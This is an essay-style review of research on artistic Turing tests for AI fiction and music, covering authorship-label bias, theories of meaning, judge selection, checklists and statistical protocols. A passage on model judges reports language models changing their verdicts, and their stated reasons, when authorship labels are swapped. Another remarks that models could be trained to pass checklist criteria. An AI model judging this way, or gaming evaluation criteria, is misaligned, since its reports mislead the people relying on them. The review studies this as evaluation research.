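In Messingschlager and Appel's experiments, an AI label reduced absorption by 0.45 standard deviations, much more than the correlation of −0.09, which corresponds to about 0.18 standard deviations. In their first experiment, 325 German participants read one of two human-written stories of under 400 words, about a couple's last goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Absorption, or "transportation", averaged 4.91 out of 7 when the story carried a human name and 4.35 when it carried the AI label.

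The introductions may have widened the gap. The AI's introduction explained that such systems work from "the structures of existing works", while the human author's said only that Mika J. Baker was born in 1956 and had studied at Dartmouth College. Some readers may have been reacting to the suggestion that the AI was imitating other work.

In their second experiment, Messingschlager and Appel gave 489 Americans the opening of a story set either in the present or in a future with robots. For the science fiction story, the AI label lowered absorption by only 0.17 standard deviations, which could be chance (p = 0.06). They suggest that readers expect an author to have relevant experience, an expectation publishers appeal to when they advertise that John le Carré worked for British intelligence. An AI may therefore seem better qualified to write about robots than about a family dinner. But a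 drop of 0.17 is weak evidence that the penalty vanishes, and robot characters made no clear difference in Raj and colleagues' experiments either.

### Would readers pay less?

Readers can give a story a low rating without giving up any money or time. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people would also give up less of both for a story with an AI label. They had GPT-4 write a story of under 1,000 words in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants first read a short biography of Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story, and the rest believed that Brown had written it.

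The story broke off as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. To read the ending, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of typing work. The researchers then drew an amount at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the drawn amount and read the ending, and everyone else kept the money or the time. Since the offer didn't set the amount, nobody could gain by understating what the ending was worth to them.

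Readers who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they offered only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes less, and spent about 2% less time reading. These three differences could easily be due to chance. Among the 36.6% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but still made almost no difference to offers.

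Abel and Johnson take this as a sign that professed bias may not turn into behaviour. Their own figures suggest more caution. A reader whose assessment was one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 should reduce offers by

0.28 × 4.8 = 1.3 cents

The experiment could rule out only effects larger than 0.18 standard deviations. If offers had a standard deviation of 15 cents, a reasonable guess for a range of 0 to 50 cents, that limit is 2.7 cents, and the experiment could have missed a fall of 1.3 cents. So the label probably has no large effect on what people will pay to finish a story, but it may have the small effect we would expect from the lower ratings.

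The participants had also read half the story by then and may have wanted to know what happened. A shopper who sees "written by AI" on a novel's cover may never start reading it. Raj and colleagues found no effect of the label on whether people would give up ten cents to read another piece, but in that experiment the label also had no clear effect on the story's appeal, unless the AI was given a name and a picture.

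### The same label in music

Experiments with music have produced less consistent results. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reviews several that found a penalty and several that found none. In one, an AI label lowered listeners' ratings of classical pieces but not electronic ones, much like the science fiction result.

Their own experiment used 76 instrumental clips, each about a minute long, all made by the AI services Suno and Stable Audio in 15 styles from swing to doom metal. The 178 participants each rated 18 clips. One group was told that AI had composed the music, and another that it came from film soundtracks. The third was told that some pieces were by humans and some by AI, and had to guess which were which.

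| What listeners believed | Liking (1 to 5) | Strength of emotion (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Composed by AI | 2.88 | 23.4 |
| From film soundtracks | 3.18 | 28.8 |
| A mixture, to be guessed | 2.87 | 21.9 |

The phrase "from film soundtracks" implies a human composer, but it also makes people think of films, so the extra 0.3 points may have come from imagined scenes or a professional production.

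When Stammer and colleagues adjusted for listeners' attitudes to AI, personality and tastes, the difference in liking shrank to 0.21 and was no longer significant (95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.43). They conclude that attitudes to AI largely drove the effect. But they had assigned listeners to labels at random, and the groups showed no significant differences in such traits, so attitudes can't easily explain a gap between them. The adjusted analysis also accounted for some listeners rating more generously than others, which makes any difference harder to establish with only about 60 people per group. Its interval still includes the original 0.3. The software made more difference than the label, as listeners liked Suno's clips 0.59 points more than Stable Audio's.

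At the end of the session, some listeners commented on the music's source rather than its sound. One wrote that AI music "undermines and abuses artists", and another wrote that the source didn't matter if the music sounded good.

### Judging the work as it stands

A story that won a competition in 2019 doesn't get worse when a researcher says that a machine wrote it. On one view, readers should therefore judge only the words, and if their ratings of quality change depending on who they think wrote the story, those ratings are measuring prejudice.

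Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) gave this view its classic form in *The Intentional Fallacy*, although they were writing about poets. They held that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a work. If a poet did what he intended, the poem itself shows it, and if he didn't, his letters and diaries will reveal only a plan that never made it into the poem. They compared a poem to a pudding or a machine, of which "one demands that it work". They also argued that a published poem belongs to the public, because it consists of words whose meanings everybody shares.

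Wimsatt and Beardsley illustrate this with a poem by John Donne, which contrasts a frightening "moving of th'earth" with a harmless trembling of the heavenly spheres. A scholar who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy took the first phrase to mean the earth's journey around the sun. They reply that this journey is smooth and never stops, while the poem describes a violent event that has ended and that people are trying to interpret. That description fits an earthquake, regardless of Donne's interest in astronomy. By the same reasoning, "ChatGPT wrote this" is a fact about a poem's history and should have no bearing on whether the poem is good.

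"The Intentional Fallacy" is only a partial defence of machine poetry. Wimsatt and Beardsley took for granted that a poem's words "come out of a head, not out of a hat". They also distinguished poems from practical messages, which succeed only if we correctly work out what the sender intended. A critic who thinks that art resembles a message can accept their account of messages and apply it to art.

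Other theorists deny that words without an author mean anything. In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined waves leaving a Wordsworth poem in the sand, a scene that *What if?* recalls. They argued that if no one wrote the poem, the marks only look like language. *Against Theory, now with bots!* uses their argument against two legal scholars who think a machine's output deserves protection as speech if the people who receive it find it meaningful.

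The beach is an imperfect comparison because a language model, unlike waves, learns from billions of sentences that people meant. Readers can also argue about a machine poem from its wording, as they can about the verse with the phone ringing upstairs. *Texts Without Authors* compares six theories of literary meaning and finds that only two show promise for AI texts. According to conventionalism, a text's meaning comes from the shared rules of language. According to the other theory, the meaning is what an imagined author of the text would have meant. Neither theory requires a real author, so a machine's poem can have a meaning under either one.

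### Art as communication

The opposing view starts from cases where the maker obviously matters. Suppose a husband gives his wife a love song for their anniversary, and she later learns that he made it by typing one line into Suno. The song sounds as good as before, but she had taken it as evidence of how well he knew her and how much effort he had put in, and it was evidence of neither. A memoir depends on its author even more directly. If it describes growing up in a mining town and burying a brother, and nobody lived through those events, the book is false, however well written it is.

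Fiction is harder to fit into this pattern. Jane Austen never married, but readers don't think less of Elizabeth Bennet's marriage because of that. Singers have long moved people with love songs that professional songwriters wrote for them. In these cases, audiences seem to want someone to have understood the feeling, even if that person didn't live the story. A language model may not meet even this weaker requirement.

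The science fiction writer Ted Chiang extends the argument to all art. *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton, 2025) summarizes his August 2024 *New Yorker* essay, "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", as arguing that artists make choices "fundamentally alien" to AI. He restated the case in an interview, Erickson's *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), saying that art is a concentrated form of intention and that generative AI dilutes that intention because a person puts in very little and gets a great deal out.

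Chiang imagines a machine that produces a new, deeply moving picture every time we press a button. He doubts that anyone could respond to each picture as they would to Picasso's *Guernica*, because knowing that another press will bring another picture makes every one disposable. He concludes that "the value of art is not solely inherent to the object", though someone might call the difference in response an irrational prejudice, since no measurement would distinguish the machine's pictures from those in a museum. Part of the value comes from what we know about how the work came to exist.

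However, his example combines two things, the lack of a human maker and an endless supply of pictures. Sunsets have no human maker either, and there will be another tomorrow, yet people are still moved by them. Chiang could answer that nobody considers a sunset a work of art, but then his example shows only that we respond to art and nature differently, not that a reader is wrong to love a machine's story as one might love a sunset.

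Chiang's account also makes authorship a matter of degree. He doesn't object to Philip K. Dick tossing coins to settle the plot of *The Man in the High Castle*, because Dick still wrote the book himself. He thinks short prompts give an artist too little control, but by his own reasoning the amount of human choice should matter. Tohar and colleagues spent seven months criticising GPT-4's Hebrew poems, which involved a lot more intention than typing one line into Suno. The readers who penalised any mention of AI equally weren't applying Chiang's theory, or at least didn't have the information to apply it.

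In *The Work of Art in an Age of Mechanical Generation*, Frank (2021) questions blind tests themselves. In a 2017 study, the public mistook AI pictures for human art at least 75% of the time, and many people preferred them to human art. Frank denies that this was a Turing test of art, because the judges made a "gut-level judgment" without stated criteria, much like someone passing a picture in a lawyer's corridor. Museum visitors look for longer and ask what the artist was responding to and trying to do. Frank considers testing for this deeper experience by asking viewers whether they perceive intention in a picture, but suspects that a machine could learn to fake the signs of intention.

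Frank's other evidence comes from prices. When experts decide that a painting isn't by Rembrandt, its price falls by "five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000, though the painting itself hasn't changed. That figure may be exaggerated, but the price does fall. This is weaker evidence about artistic value, because buyers also pay for rarity and prestige, and someone who loved the painting when it was thought to be a Rembrandt may only have been impressed by the name.

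The objection to quick judgements is sound for pictures seen at a glance and for the 50-word passages in the *New York Times* quiz. It is weaker when trained readers spend half an hour on a complete story. Even in a blind test, they can ask what the writer was trying to do, though they can't find out whether a person wrote the story.

### What hiding the label removes

Defenders of judging the work alone can make a strong argument from the false labels. Readers penalised human stories that they thought were by AI, so they must have been reacting to what the instructions told them rather than noticing the absence of a mind. The best counterargument is that a false belief can still justify a reaction. If the husband had written the song himself and a friend lied to his wife that it came from Suno, her disappointment would still make sense.

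The two sides may be right about different ratings. Abel and Johnson's readers found the same story more predictable when they thought ChatGPT had written it, which looks like bias because the label doesn't change the plot. They also found it less authentic, which may be a reasonable conclusion from what the researchers had told them. A single score for "quality" or "appeal" combines both kinds of reaction, and no experiment so far has shown how much of the penalty comes from each.

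A blind test removes both, so it is the right way to find out whether a machine can write a story that works as well as a person's for readers who don't know the source. It also rules out label bias in a model judge. It can't show whether the two stories are worth the same to readers who do know the source. A study with true labels can measure how much knowing the source changes their response, but people will still disagree about whether it should.

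Leaving off the label may not remove the bias, either. In Stammer and colleagues' study, listeners who had to guess the composer liked the music no better than those who believed all of it was by AI. The soundtrack label may have raised the other group's scores, but suspecting that music is by AI may also lower ratings as much as being certain of it. If so, Read's objection to the *New York Times* quiz, that people may have been guessing the author instead of judging the prose, applies to any blind test whose judges know machines are involved.

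Memoir is the hardest case for a blind test. Judges can compare the prose of two accounts of a brother's funeral without knowing who wrote them, but most readers of a memoir care whether the writer really had a brother who died.

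## Who can judge such work, and by what criteria?

After removing the authorship label, test designers must still choose who should judge the work. Business students, literary critics and language models have all judged machine fiction, and their verdicts differ so much that the choice of judge can decide the result.

### Why do general readers and experts disagree?

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalysed five datasets in which 101 readers had judged 1,471 short texts written by people or machines. Business students preferred the machine's film synopses 57.6% of the time. Critics preferred GPT-4's synopses to those of the novelist Patricio Pron 13.1% of the time. Literary professionals preferred chatbot stories to ones from *The New Yorker* only 2.2% of the time.

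For each reader, the team trained a program to predict which of two texts that reader would rate higher, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length. They then grouped the readers by the features that mattered most to them. Most general readers fell into a group that cared about readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, while most experts fell into one that cared about range of topics, sentence rhythm and changes in emotional tone.

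But the two kinds of reader judged different texts, so the programs may have detected differences between the datasets. The fine-tuning experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence because everyone judged the same pairs. Experts still chose the prompted excerpts far less often than general readers did. After fine-tuning, experts favoured the machine's excerpts, so they were not simply loyal to human writing. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed expert writers who had made such choices and found that preferring the machine's prose had shaken their confidence in their own taste.

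A likely reason for the gap is that experts have read more. A metaphor that seems fresh to someone who reads two novels a year may be the hundredth of its kind for a literary agent.

General readers also agree little with one another, with a kappa of around 0.1 on quality in the fine-tuning experiment. Their disagreement could be noise or differences in taste. Suppose 100 readers split evenly over every pair of stories. If they choose at random, about half will switch sides when they see the same pair a month later. If half of them prefer spare prose and half prefer ornate prose, hardly anyone will switch. Kappa is about zero in both cases, so researchers can only tell noise from taste by showing readers some pairs twice.

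Marco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in taste. They have a point, since no program could learn the preferences of a reader who chose at random. But some of the disagreement is surely noise. Earlier research found that paid online workers spent only seconds on long texts, and another study estimated that 33% to 46% of such workers used a language model to do the task. Low agreement is therefore better evidence of varied taste when it comes from attentive volunteers than from hurried workers. Where tastes differ, *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) warns that a majority vote can erase meaningful disagreement.

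### Readers who recognise machine text

Some judges can recognize AI writing without a label. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested readers on 300 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half from the same headlines. In the first batch, four people who rarely used AI, or didn't use it for writing, identified 57% of the machine articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. They did no better than chance, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

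Five people who often used AI for writing flagged 93% of the AI-written articles in that batch and 3% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of all 300 articles. It was right even about articles that OpenAI's o1-pro had written using a guide to the clues these readers looked for. They noticed overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", and quotations in which every expert sounds the same. The inexperienced readers took fancy words as a sign of AI and good grammar as a sign of a human writer.

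Frequent use of AI is not enough, however. The researchers screened ten more people who often used AI and had edited or written professionally, and only four passed. Even among the final five, one caught none of the disguised o1-pro articles. The majority vote is still good evidence of what a selected panel can do, because the panel judged 240 of the 300 articles after it was selected.

These were articles, but a small pilot used stories from a Reddit forum, 30 written by people and a machine version of each. The four inexperienced readers identified 62.5% of the machine stories, and the published averages imply that the one experienced reader identified 29 of the 30. But many clues were superficial, since Reddit authors wrote in capitals or shortened "you" to "u". Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer leave better-edited fiction to future work.

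In an artistic Turing test, these readers are the best judges of whether AI wrote a work, but they are a poor choice for measuring preference because they effectively know whether each work came from a human or an AI.

### Are model judges any better?

Language models are cheap judges and don't tire, but authorship labels sway them even more than they sway people. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 models picked which of the two versions better matched each style.

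| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The bias, the difference between the last two rows, is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. All 13 models were more biased than the average person. The neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar bias in the models, so Queneau's fame can't be the whole explanation.

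One exercise bans the letter "e". Queneau's translator followed the rule, but GPT-4 broke it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when the authorship labels were correct and 64% when they were swapped. The share of people choosing it fell from 39% to 18% when the labels were swapped, though only about 30 people saw each condition.

In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's versions against Queneau's and explained their choices. Swapping the labels changed the choice in 32.5% of cases. About 29% of choices moved towards the text now labelled human and only 3% moved away, a net gain of 25.8 points for the machine's version. Random inconsistency would produce changes in both directions, so it can explain little of this shift. The reasons changed too. When a model discussed rule-following both times, it changed which version it argued for on that criterion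 in 30% of cases, compared with only 9% for clarity.

*Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (Arita, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that people often had difficulty telling a model's critiques of paintings from those of experts. Since models can sound like critics, fluent reasons are weak evidence of good judgement.

Hiding the labels removes this bias, but a model may still favour machine prose. The 49.4% in the table suggests that it doesn't, at least when matching passages to a style. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found otherwise when a model scored stories. People rated the human and machine stories about equally on most of 11 qualities, but the model gave every machine story a perfect score on several, including originality and creativity. Its scores therefore can't be used to rank the machine stories on those qualities. They also cast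 doubt on the scores of about 9 out of 10 for writing quality that a model judge gave Wan and Chen's generated novels. Making a model choose between two texts at least prevents it from giving both full marks.

How often models agree with human judges of writing depends on who the judges are. In *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), the best off-the-shelf model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with Reddit readers on 73% of 2,480 pairs of stories. Models trained on such preferences reached 78%. On the harder set of pairs used in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models averaged 53.9%, where guessing gives 50%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes how that set was made. Eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning a common standard, then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. Both texts in each pair came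 from models and were similar in length and free of grammatical and factual errors.

Without those easy cues, the models had little basis for judgment. The set is closer than Reddit votes to what a literary panel judges, though it also includes advertising and functional documents, so it doesn't test fiction alone. Training may help. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites one study in which a small model trained on book reviews matched human ratings of whole books better than GPT-4o did, and another in which training on human ratings made no difference.

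### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

The best-known checklist for fiction comes from *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), whose results are for models that are now outdated. The researchers adapted the checklist from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, in which people do tasks such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object. They collected 126 suggested ways to judge a story from eight writers and writing teachers, then condensed these into 14 yes-or-no questions under Torrance's four headings.

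Ten other experts then judged 48 stories of about 1,400 words. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. For every one of those, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from a one-sentence plot summary and lengthened it to about the original's length. Three experts read each story without knowing its source and explained every answer in writing. The table shows how often they answered yes to one question from each heading.

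| Heading and question (shortened) | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency: does the ending feel natural and earned? | 92% | 33% | 19% | 8% |
| Flexibility: are the turns surprising and appropriate? | 89% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| Originality: is it free of clichés? | 92% | 19% | 44% | 3% |
| Elaboration: does it have a surface and a subtext? | 89% | 6% | 11% | 3% |
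| All 14 questions | 85% | 30% | 28% | 9% |

The headings no longer have their original meanings. Torrance used "fluency" for the number of ideas a person produces, but here it covers pacing, endings and coherence. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets stories from one of the world's most selective magazines against stories that chatbots had to pad to length.

The experts agreed moderately on single questions, with an average kappa of 0.41, but almost all of this could come from the gap between the four sources. Suppose a share *p* of the answers about one source's stories are yes, and judges otherwise answer independently. Two judges then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For the subtext question, this averages 0.86 across the four sources. The overall share of yes answers is 27%, which makes chance agreement 0.60, so

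kappa = (0.86 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.65

The reported figure is 0.66, but the same calculation across all 14 questions gives an average of about 0.40. The experts clearly agreed that *The New Yorker*'s stories were better than the chatbots'. The figures are little evidence that they would agree on which of two good stories is better, and that kind of agreement matters more as machine stories improve.

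The three chatbots also answered the questions, and their answers had almost no correlation with the experts'. The survey of narrative methods points out that the experts agreed only moderately with one another, but a model as good as another expert should have matched that level of agreement.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, had more success with a later model, Qwen2.5-72B, on five of the questions. They left out one human judge at a time and checked whether the model agreed more closely with the remaining judges than the omitted judge did, with some allowance for error. The model passed, but if the check used the original mix of stories, a model could do well just by distinguishing *New Yorker* stories from chatbot ones.

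Later models' results are hard to compare with the original ones. On Hou and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.57 for creative writing, GPT-4.1 0.52 and Claude 3 Sonnet 0.51. These scores combine the five questions with automatic measures such as variety of wording, and there is no human score for comparison. In *NarrativeLoom* (2026), four experts applied all 14 questions to 40 newer stories, but the stories came from a study comparing AI storytelling systems, so they can't show how far AI is from professional fiction either.

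### Judging without a checklist

The psychologist Teresa Amabile took the opposite approach. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, experts in a field rate works without any set criteria, and their collective judgement is the measure of creativity. It works because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the ratings of any two experts correlate at *r*, the average of *k* experts has a reliability of

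*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of only 0.3, ten experts reach 3 / 3.7, or 0.81.

An expert can reward a quality that a list of criteria leaves out. But readers can't learn what a weak story lacks from ratings without reasons, and an average can hide disagreement. Ten judges who all give a story 6 out of 10 produce the same average as five who give it 10 and five who give it 2. A story that divides judges may be more original, so the spread of the ratings is worth publishing too.

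Some rubrics fall between the two methods. *CLIN* (2026) describes one, based on Boden's theory of creativity, in which critics judge a story's attractiveness and originality, whether it belongs in an anthology and whether it has a voice of its own. Critics can decide for themselves what matters when they answer the anthology question.

Music researchers are further from a common standard. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, found that most studies reduce aesthetic quality to how much listeners like a piece or how interesting they find it. The survey distinguishes between liking, emotional response, and aesthetic judgement of qualities such as elegance and coherence. Inexperienced listeners asked about "quality" may rate the recording instead of the music. Lerch and colleagues consider results from different studies essentially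 impossible to compare.

### Questions a judge can answer from the text

Broad words such as "coherent" can cause the same confusion. In the datasets Marco and colleagues studied, neighbouring sentences were less similar in the human stories that experts favoured than in the machine stories. A program that treats such similarity as coherence would give good fiction lower scores. It is safer to ask judges about things they can point to in the text.

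| Quality | Question | Evidence to give |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Which early detail does the ending depend on? | The detail, and the later passage that uses it |
| Coherence | Does anyone act without a believable motive? | The action, and any earlier sign of a motive |
| Storytelling | When did you know how it would end? | The sentence where you knew |
| Storytelling | Which turn surprised you, and was it fair? | The turn, and what prepared for it |
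| Lyrical meaning | Who is speaking, to whom, and what has happened? | The words that support your reading |
| Lyrical meaning | Which image would change your reading if you replaced it? | The image, and the reading it rules out |
| Emotional effect | Where did you feel something, and what was it? | The line, and what led up to it |

For *Pride and Prejudice*, a judge could name Darcy's letter as the turn and quote Wickham's earlier evasions. In the verse about the phone bill, the image "upstairs" supports the reading that someone has died. Judges must be free to answer "nowhere" or "nothing", or they will invent evidence to be polite.

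A second judge can then check whether the quotations support the answers. This would have caught the mistake of the model that praised GPT-4's version of Queneau's exercise for "effectively omitting" the letter "e". Contradictions are better checked separately, by software and a human editor. Emotion is the hardest to check, because a quoted line can't prove that anyone felt anything. But if many readers independently mark the same line, it probably caused the feeling. A transportation questionnaire can measure how absorbed they were overall.

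These questions don't settle how much each answer should count. The philosopher Noël Carroll, whose theory Arita and colleagues use, separates a work's success value, or how far it achieves its aims, from its reception value, which depends on the audience's response. Judges following Carroll would first describe a story's aims, so they wouldn't mark down a comic sketch for not making anyone cry.

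### What a checklist can miss

Counting yes answers favours stories that do everything acceptably. Kafka's "Give It Up", in which a policeman refuses to direct a lost man, has almost no setting, no developed characters and no diversity of perspectives. It would probably fail several of the 14 questions, while a competent story about a village festival might pass them. Even *The New Yorker*'s stories passed the character development question only 61% of the time and the originality of form question only 64%.

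Developers could also train models to pass the test. Machine stories already contain more sensory description than human ones, and Claude 1.3 scored 58% on "believable at the sensory level", one of its best results on any question. A model could gain a mark on that question by adding details such as the smell of rain to every scene, without telling a better story.

Originality is especially hard to judge because it depends on other works. Hou and colleagues found that models' scores for novelty had weak or negative correlations with their other scores, and they point out that novelty always raises the question "novel compared to what?" A judge can't answer that by quoting from a single story, so here too the judge needs several works by the same model and several by each human writer.

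A checklist is more useful for explaining a verdict than for reaching one. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues also had their experts rank the four stories in each group by preference, and the *New Yorker* story came first 89% of the time. With a gap that wide, the ranking and the checklist were bound to agree, but they may disagree when comparing two strong stories. A story that judges love despite its low checklist score deserves to be reread before anyone calls it a failure.

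## How should an artistic Turing test be run and scored?

Turing left open the number of judges, their qualifications and the length of his test, as Kvak (2022) points out in *Towards Evaluation of Autonomously Generated Musical Compositions*. Kvak's own test, which set machine-made music against pieces by Antonín Dvořák, shows why these details matter. Three people answered five questions each and got 4 of the 15 right. The 95% confidence interval for their score runs from about 8% to 55%, so the judges may have been almost completely fooled or may have done slightly better than chance.

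The artistic Turing test has no standard protocol yet. The protocol below combines precautions from several experiments and adds some that they lacked. It is written for short stories and would need only small changes for poems or lyrics.

### Setting up the contest

1. Fix the form and the length, for instance short stories of 4,000 to 5,000 words. This avoids the mismatch in length that complicated Appel and colleagues' experiment.
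2. Write 100 briefs. Each describes a situation in about 100 words without giving a theme or an ending, and both sides write from the same briefs.
3. Recruit amateurs, professionals and prize-winning authors as three separate comparison groups, with 100 writers in each. Every writer produces one new story, which neither the judges nor the model can have seen before. At the 25 cents a word that Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate for MFA-trained writers, each group's stories would cost about $110,000.
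4. Decide how much human help the model gets. It might write from a single prompt, plan and revise by itself, or work with a person who logs every prompt, edit and hour. These are three different contestants, and each needs its own results.
5. If the model writes several drafts, choose one at random.
6. Prepare all the texts in the same way. If software corrects the grammar of the machine stories, it must correct the human ones too.
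7. Publish the plan before collecting any judgments, including the main comparisons, the number of judges and the rules for excluding them.

### Why a random draft?

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) measured how much difference the fifth step makes. The researchers gave the language model GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professional poets, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and it wrote several continuations of each. Some judges saw the real poem paired with the continuation the researchers agreed was best, while others saw it paired with one drawn at random.

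| Machine poem | Judges who identified it | Judges who preferred the human poem |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Picked by the researchers | 53.7% | 62.3% |

The percentages are averages over ten pairs per judge, with 185 judges for detection and another 384 for preference. Hand-picking the machine's poems reduced the judges' advantage over guessing by about three-quarters. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these scores don't show how current models would perform, but picking the best of several drafts today gives a model the same kind of help.

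Picking the best of several machine stories can help the machine a great deal. Suppose a model's stories are as good on average as a group of writers' stories, and vary as much in quality. If someone picks the best of ten machine stories and compares it with one random human story, the machine will win 10 times out of 11, because each of the 11 stories is equally likely to be the best. This assumes that the person picking has the same taste as the judges.

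Human work goes through selection too. Angelou's published poems are the ones she and her editors chose to keep, so comparing them with a random machine draft favors the human. A fair test compares first drafts with first drafts, or lets both sides write the same number of drafts and has an outsider pick the best from each. Köbis and Mossink call for standard selection rules and suggest that other participants could do the picking.

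### Who judges what, and when

The protocol needs separate panels for preference and detection, because a question about AI can change how people read. In Köbis and Mossink's first experiment, all the judges knew that each pair contained one machine poem. Human poems won 55.9% of comparisons when judges didn't know which poem was which, and 58.2% when they did. In the second experiment the figures were 65.4% and 64.4%. Neither difference was significant, though research on authorship labels usually finds an effect. The judges without labels may already have been trying to guess the author.

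The preference panel should therefore not be told about AI at first. Each judge reads two stories in random order, chooses the better one, and compares them on coherence, storytelling and emotional effect, supporting their answers with quotations. The organisers then reveal who wrote each story and ask the judges to choose again. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether their readers would still prefer the machine's prose after learning its source, which this second choice would help to answer. But some judges may stick to their first choice to look consistent, so another group should see the true labels from the start.

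The detection panel knows that each pair contains exactly one machine story and must pick it out. Judges can't answer "can't tell", because that would make the 50% chance level meaningless. A small payment for each right answer gives them a reason to try. Köbis and Mossink offered €0.50 for a correct answer and found no earlier Turing test that had paid judges for accuracy. In their second experiment, they also asked judges how many of the ten pairs they had got right, and paid for good estimates. The average estimate was 5.99 and the average score was 5.94. The test should collect such estimates too, because judges who score 50% but believe they scored 90% are easy to deceive.

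Organisers also need a way to remove careless judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded general readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. Figueiredo and colleagues added a trap to their listening test by pairing the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with a machine-made song that announces it is not human. Of the 504 people who reached the trap, only 337 both knew the symphony and answered correctly. Requiring both probably removed some attentive listeners who had never heard the symphony. For stories, a question about an event on the last page would test attention without requiring general knowledge.

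### Why 53% correct doesn't prove a match

Suppose a detection panel makes 200 independent judgments and gets 106 right, or 53%. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% in more than a third of such tests, so this result doesn't establish whether the panel can spot machine stories. The 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 60%, and a true rate of 60% would mean that judges recognise the machine story in one pair out of five and guess in the rest. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls reporting such results as "no difference" a fundamental misinterpretation.

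No experiment can show that detection is exactly 50%. It can show that detection is close to 50%, through a procedure called equivalence testing. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual version, which consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Before the experiment, the organisers choose a margin, the smallest difference from chance that they would care about. Here it is 5 percentage points.
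2. One test checks whether the data rule out a true rate of 55% or more.
3. The other checks whether they rule out 45% or less.
4. If both succeed, the organisers can say that detection is within 5 points of chance.

At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. For 106 right answers out of 200, the 90% interval is 47% to 59%, so the result is inconclusive.

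The margin is a matter of judgement. In medicine, patients can help set it. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that researchers use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, the difference at which patients say they feel slightly better. Art has no such convention, but 55% is easy to interpret. It is the score expected from someone who recognises the machine story in one pair out of ten and guesses in the other nine.

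The number of independent judgments needed for a margin of 5 points is

*n* = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 860

The 0.25 is the variance of a single guess, 0.5 × 0.5. The 1.645 sets the 5% error level, and the 1.282 gives the test an 80% chance of succeeding if the true rate is exactly 50%. A margin of 2.5 points would require four times as many judgments, about 3,400. If the true rate is 52%, the chance of success with 860 judgments is only about 54%, so a careful organiser would collect more.

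By this standard, Köbis and Mossink's subtitle, "people cannot differentiate AI-generated from human-written poetry", overstates the results. People could tell the difference with the randomly drawn poems. They scored 53.7% with the picked ones, and the 90% interval, about 50% to 57%, extends beyond the margin.

### How 1,682 readers can be worth 112

The 860 judgments have to be independent, but judgments of the same story usually aren't. If a machine story contains an obvious giveaway, nearly everyone who reads it will spot it, so the fiftieth reader adds hardly any information about the model's other stories.

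Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between different people's judgments of the same work. If each work has *m* judges, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgments. Sears and Weisberg's main experiment had 1,682 readers for six stories, or about 280 per story. If we assume ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 279 × 0.05, or about 15, so the 1,682 readings are equivalent to about 112 independent ones.

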